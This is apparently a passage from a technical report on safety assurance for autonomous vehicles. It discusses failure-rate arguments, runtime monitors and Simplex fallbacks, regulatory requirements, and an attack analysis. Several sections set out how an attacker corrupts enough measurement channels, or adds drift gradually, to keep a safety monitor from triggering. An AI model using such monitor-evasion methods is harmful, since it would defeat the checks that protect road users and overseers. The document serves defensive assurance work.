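If an attacker alters a fraction a of all frames, the overall rate of undetected errors in clear weather is (1 − a) × 0.00001 + a × 0.51. Attacks cause half of these errors when they reach about one frame in 50,000. Nobody has measured a, so an engineer can't combine the two rates into a single average. The argument needs one miss rate for the system's own errors and a separate one for attacks within a stated budget.

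*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, advises engineers not to assume that diverse components fail independently, and to assess the correlation by experiment where possible. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call it simplistic to claim that two components that each fail once in 10,000 cases will fail together only once in 100 million. They also argue that nobody can validate the independence this claim requires.

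Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 100 million with 95% confidence takes about 300 million independent trials without a failure. Testing the classifier and the monitor separately takes about 30,000 trials each, but the monitor's trials have to be errors that the classifier really makes in use. At one error per 10,000 inputs, collecting 30,000 errors takes 300 million inputs. An engineer can avoid that work by making errors artificially, for example by adding noise to images, but then has to assume that the monitor detects real errors as reliably as artificial ones.

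### When an attacker controls the monitor's measurements

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) works out how many measurements an attacker can corrupt before a Simplex system loses its guarantee. In the mobile phone network it studies, a learned controller balances the load between neighbouring cells, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback if a cell approaches overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own.

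The condition, called 2q-sparse observability, requires that if an attacker can corrupt q measurement channels, the monitor can still work out the state of the system after losing any 2q channels. For example, if three sensors measure the same distance and at most one is corrupt, readings of 50, 50 and 10 metres mean that the distance is 50 metres. With only two sensors, the monitor cannot determine which of the readings 50 and 10 metres is correct. The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes and in Tramèr's theorem.

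If the condition fails, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker finds two courses of events, one safe and one unsafe, whose measurements differ on only 2q channels.
2. The attacker uses influence over the learned controller to steer the system along the unsafe course.
3. On q of those channels, the attacker replaces the readings with the ones the safe course would produce.
4. The other q channels still report the truth. But the readings as a whole fit the safe course equally well, with an attack on those q honest channels.

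Al-Eryani simulated this on a ring of six cells with eight channels, six fed by phones and two by counters inside the base stations. The system could tolerate one corrupt channel, and the attack corrupted two. The true load deviation passed the overload threshold of 1 at step 16 and reached 52.9. Meanwhile, the monitor's estimate of the deviation shrank below 0.1, and the monitor never switched to the fallback during the 30 steps.

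That monitor picked one explanation that fitted the readings, and the attacker had arranged which one. Others did better against the same attack.

| Monitor's rule | Largest deviation | Switched to fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept one explanation, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Fit all channels at once by least squares | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switch whenever the explanations disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
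| Act on the worst explanation that fits | 0.580 | Step 13 |

Al-Eryani considers the last rule the best available. Without measurement noise, the true state is always among the explanations that fit, so the worst of them is at least as bad as the true state and the monitor can't miss a real danger. The attacker can still push the system close to the switching point and force the fallback at will. In a phone network this reduces capacity, but on a motorway a forced emergency stop could cause the kind of accident the monitor is meant to prevent.

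An engineer can calculate the risk from random sensor faults using the rate at which they occur, but an attack of this kind has no such rate. With one corrupt channel, the monitor in the example always recovers the true state. With two, the attacker can produce a safe and an unsafe course with identical measurements. Every monitor that reads only those channels must then either interrupt the safe course or let the unsafe one continue, however much data or computing power it has. The guarantee therefore holds up to a certain number of corrupt channels and fails completely beyond it, rather than weakening gradually.

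With a third trusted counter in the base stations, the counters alone determine the state, so the system can tolerate corruption of all six phone channels. This requires the monitor to use the fact that the attacker can't reach the counters. A monitor that ignores this fact can tolerate corruption of only two of the same nine channels.

Authenticating the data does not help, because someone can manipulate what the sensor measures. A phone can accurately report poor reception that its owner deliberately caused, and a camera can accurately record a sticker placed to mislead the system.

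Al-Eryani's numbers do not apply to a car. They come from a linear model of a small network, and they assume that the attacker corrupts the same channels throughout and has an exact copy of the model. When the copy was off by 1%, the attack was detectable in 92% of simulated cases, and when it was off by 0.5%, in 76%. The attacker could also write any value to a corrupted channel, while a small perturbation can change a pixel by only a few intensity levels. Al-Eryani also studied a limited attacker and found that the example network could tolerate a shift of about 0.13 on every phone channel at once. For a camera, though, a small shift in the pixels can produce a large shift in the network's output, so the limit would have to apply to the output. GUARDIAN's bounds provide such a limit.

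The basic argument carries over because it requires only two situations that give the same readings. A monitor that reads only the attacked camera has no equivalent of the trusted counters.

### The case for guards, and its weak point

Bloomfield and Rushby come from dependability engineering, the discipline behind aircraft control systems and railway signalling. It requires a near-complete understanding of what a critical component can do, which they consider unattainable for machine learning. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler guards. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has moved from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and they think it should move in the opposite direction.

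How much a monitor adds to a safety argument depends on its type. Engineers can analyse a braking rule of a few lines completely, which supports a much stronger claim than any number of tests. For a second neural network, they have only a measured miss rate, and the network's misses may not be independent of the failures of the component it monitors. Nearly all the adversarial-example detectors tested since 2017 are of this second type.

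On a public road, however, even the braking rule depends on information about where the other vehicles are. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), observe that every such system acts on a model of its surroundings, that in a self-driving car learned perception builds this model, and that the model's accuracy cannot be assured. The assured guard then depends on an input that is not assured, as in the example of the stereo camera. Guards also raise false alarms, so each added guard makes the vehicle stop more often.

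*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly treats monitors as one layer of defence in depth, and expects learned sensors to need other measures, such as different forms of diversity. Hobbs and colleagues are more enthusiastic about runtime assurance, but still warn that it should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

The central question in the dispute is whether a monitor can check for the dangerous condition without learned perception. It can for an aircraft approaching the ground or a factory robot with a laser sensor, but nobody has shown how to do this for a car that must tell a pedestrian from a shadow.

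### Designs that ask less of the monitor

The most direct response is to give the monitor a sensor that the attack doesn't reach. A laser or radar measures distance without recognising anything, so a pattern printed to fool a camera network has no obvious effect on it. Al-Eryani's condition shows how much this helps. Two distance sensors can reveal that one of them is wrong, but identifying which one requires a third, so a car with two has to fall back whenever they disagree. If each is wrong on one frame in 1,000, independently, they will disagree about 216 times an hour at 30 frames a second, before any filtering. Some facts also can't be checked with a second kind of sensor. A laser, for example, cannot read the colour of a traffic light. And if one network blends camera and laser data before the monitor gets the result, the laser may no longer provide a separate check. Bhupathiraju and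 colleagues found the same basic weakness in a model that combined stereo vision with lidar.

Physical plausibility checks need less computation. They compare successive readings with what objects can do, so a lorry that jumps 20 metres between two frames fails at once. However, an attacker can stay within the limits by introducing the error gradually. If the check has to allow for an obstacle moving at up to 10 metres per second, at 30 frames per second it must accept a discrepancy of a third of a metre per frame. An attacker who adds that much to every frame builds up an error of 20 metres in two seconds, and the readings match those of an obstacle driving away. The umbrella attack that evaded PercepGuard relied on the same kind of consistency.

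Another approach is to assume that every reading may be wrong by a certain amount, rather than try to decide which readings are wrong. In the braking example, a controller that allows for an error of 20 metres brakes when the measured distance drops below 47 metres instead of 27. This would have prevented the crash, but the car would also brake 20 metres early whenever the camera was right.

In practice the loss of performance can be smaller, because perception errors differ between situations. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applied the idea to simulated cruise control. The method first learned from data which true positions were possible for each perception estimate. While driving, it steered or braked for the riskiest of these positions. It kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation without it, and the corrected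 runs took only 2.8% longer on average.

Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to errors outside the learned range. They varied the weather and the road but did not include an attacker, who would have reason to look for such errors. A bound learned from fog and rain therefore can't support a claim about attacks. GUARDIAN calculates its bound for a deliberate perturbation, but so far only for very small images and only when the maximum size of the perturbation is known.

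The remaining option is to restrict where and how the vehicle operates, which Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss. A shuttle on a fenced site can stop for every obstacle, so its monitor doesn't have to recognise pedestrians, and stopping there is safe. Low speed reduces the harm even when the monitor fails. At 10 metres per second, a car whose camera overestimates distance by 20 metres would not brake at all, but would hit the obstacle with about a third of the energy of the car that braked late from 20 metres per second. Restrictions make the vehicle less useful. They also have to be enforced, and one such as "no driving in fog" needs a monitor for fog.

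These designs combine well because an attack that passes one does not necessarily pass the next. Whether a particular combination works again depends on whether its parts share a cause of failure. He and colleagues' combinations of detectors failed, which is a reason to test a combination rather than judge it by analysis alone.

### What rules and standards require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires the security measures for a high-risk AI system to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. A separate paragraph covers ordinary errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness.

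The article specifies no detection rate, false-positive rate, perturbation budget or type of attacker. Providers must declare the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and aimed to inform the standards meant to supply the details. Those standards are late, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

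Partly because of this delay, an amendment that National Law Review dates to July 2026 postponed the duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

On neither date does the article become directly binding on cars or aircraft. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2* exempts products in one part of *Annex I* from most of the Act, and that part includes the type approval of motor vehicles. The Act instead amends the laws for each sector. *Article 108* amends civil aviation law so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. A carmaker's duties will therefore depend on vehicle rules, which may be worded differently.

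Aviation guidance is more specific about design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists three places to monitor a learned component, but choosing where to monitor does not show that a monitor there will catch errors. Dario and colleagues placed monitors at several points in a landing system, and together the monitors missed about half of the system's errors.

For road vehicles, standards divide the problem by cause. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene in low sun. It excludes cyberattacks, which a separate standard covers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI components, including how to derive requirements for them and argue that the requirements are met. Both leave the manufacturer to set and justify its own targets. Dividing hazards by cause suits perception poorly, because a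 striped fence and a projected pattern of stripes can produce the same false distance. An engineer who treats the fence as a safety problem and leaves the projection to the security team may end up with two arguments based on different miss rates for the same monitor.

NIST AI 100-2, a voluntary taxonomy from the US standards institute, lists three classes of defence that have proved resilient against adversarial examples: adversarial training, formal verification, and randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input. All three aim to make the classifier's answer more reliable, and none of them is a detector.

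A manufacturer can meet a duty to have detection measures much more easily than it can show that detection works. It could install a detector that catches 99% of fixed attacks and almost no adaptive ones, and still cite it as a measure for detecting adversarial examples. An assessor who wants evidence that detection works has to ask for the bypass rate under an adaptive attack carried out by someone other than the manufacturer, with the attack budget and the detector's false-positive rate stated. The assessor also needs the monitor's miss rate on errors that the vehicle's own perception system made on the road, because artificial faults may differ from those errors.
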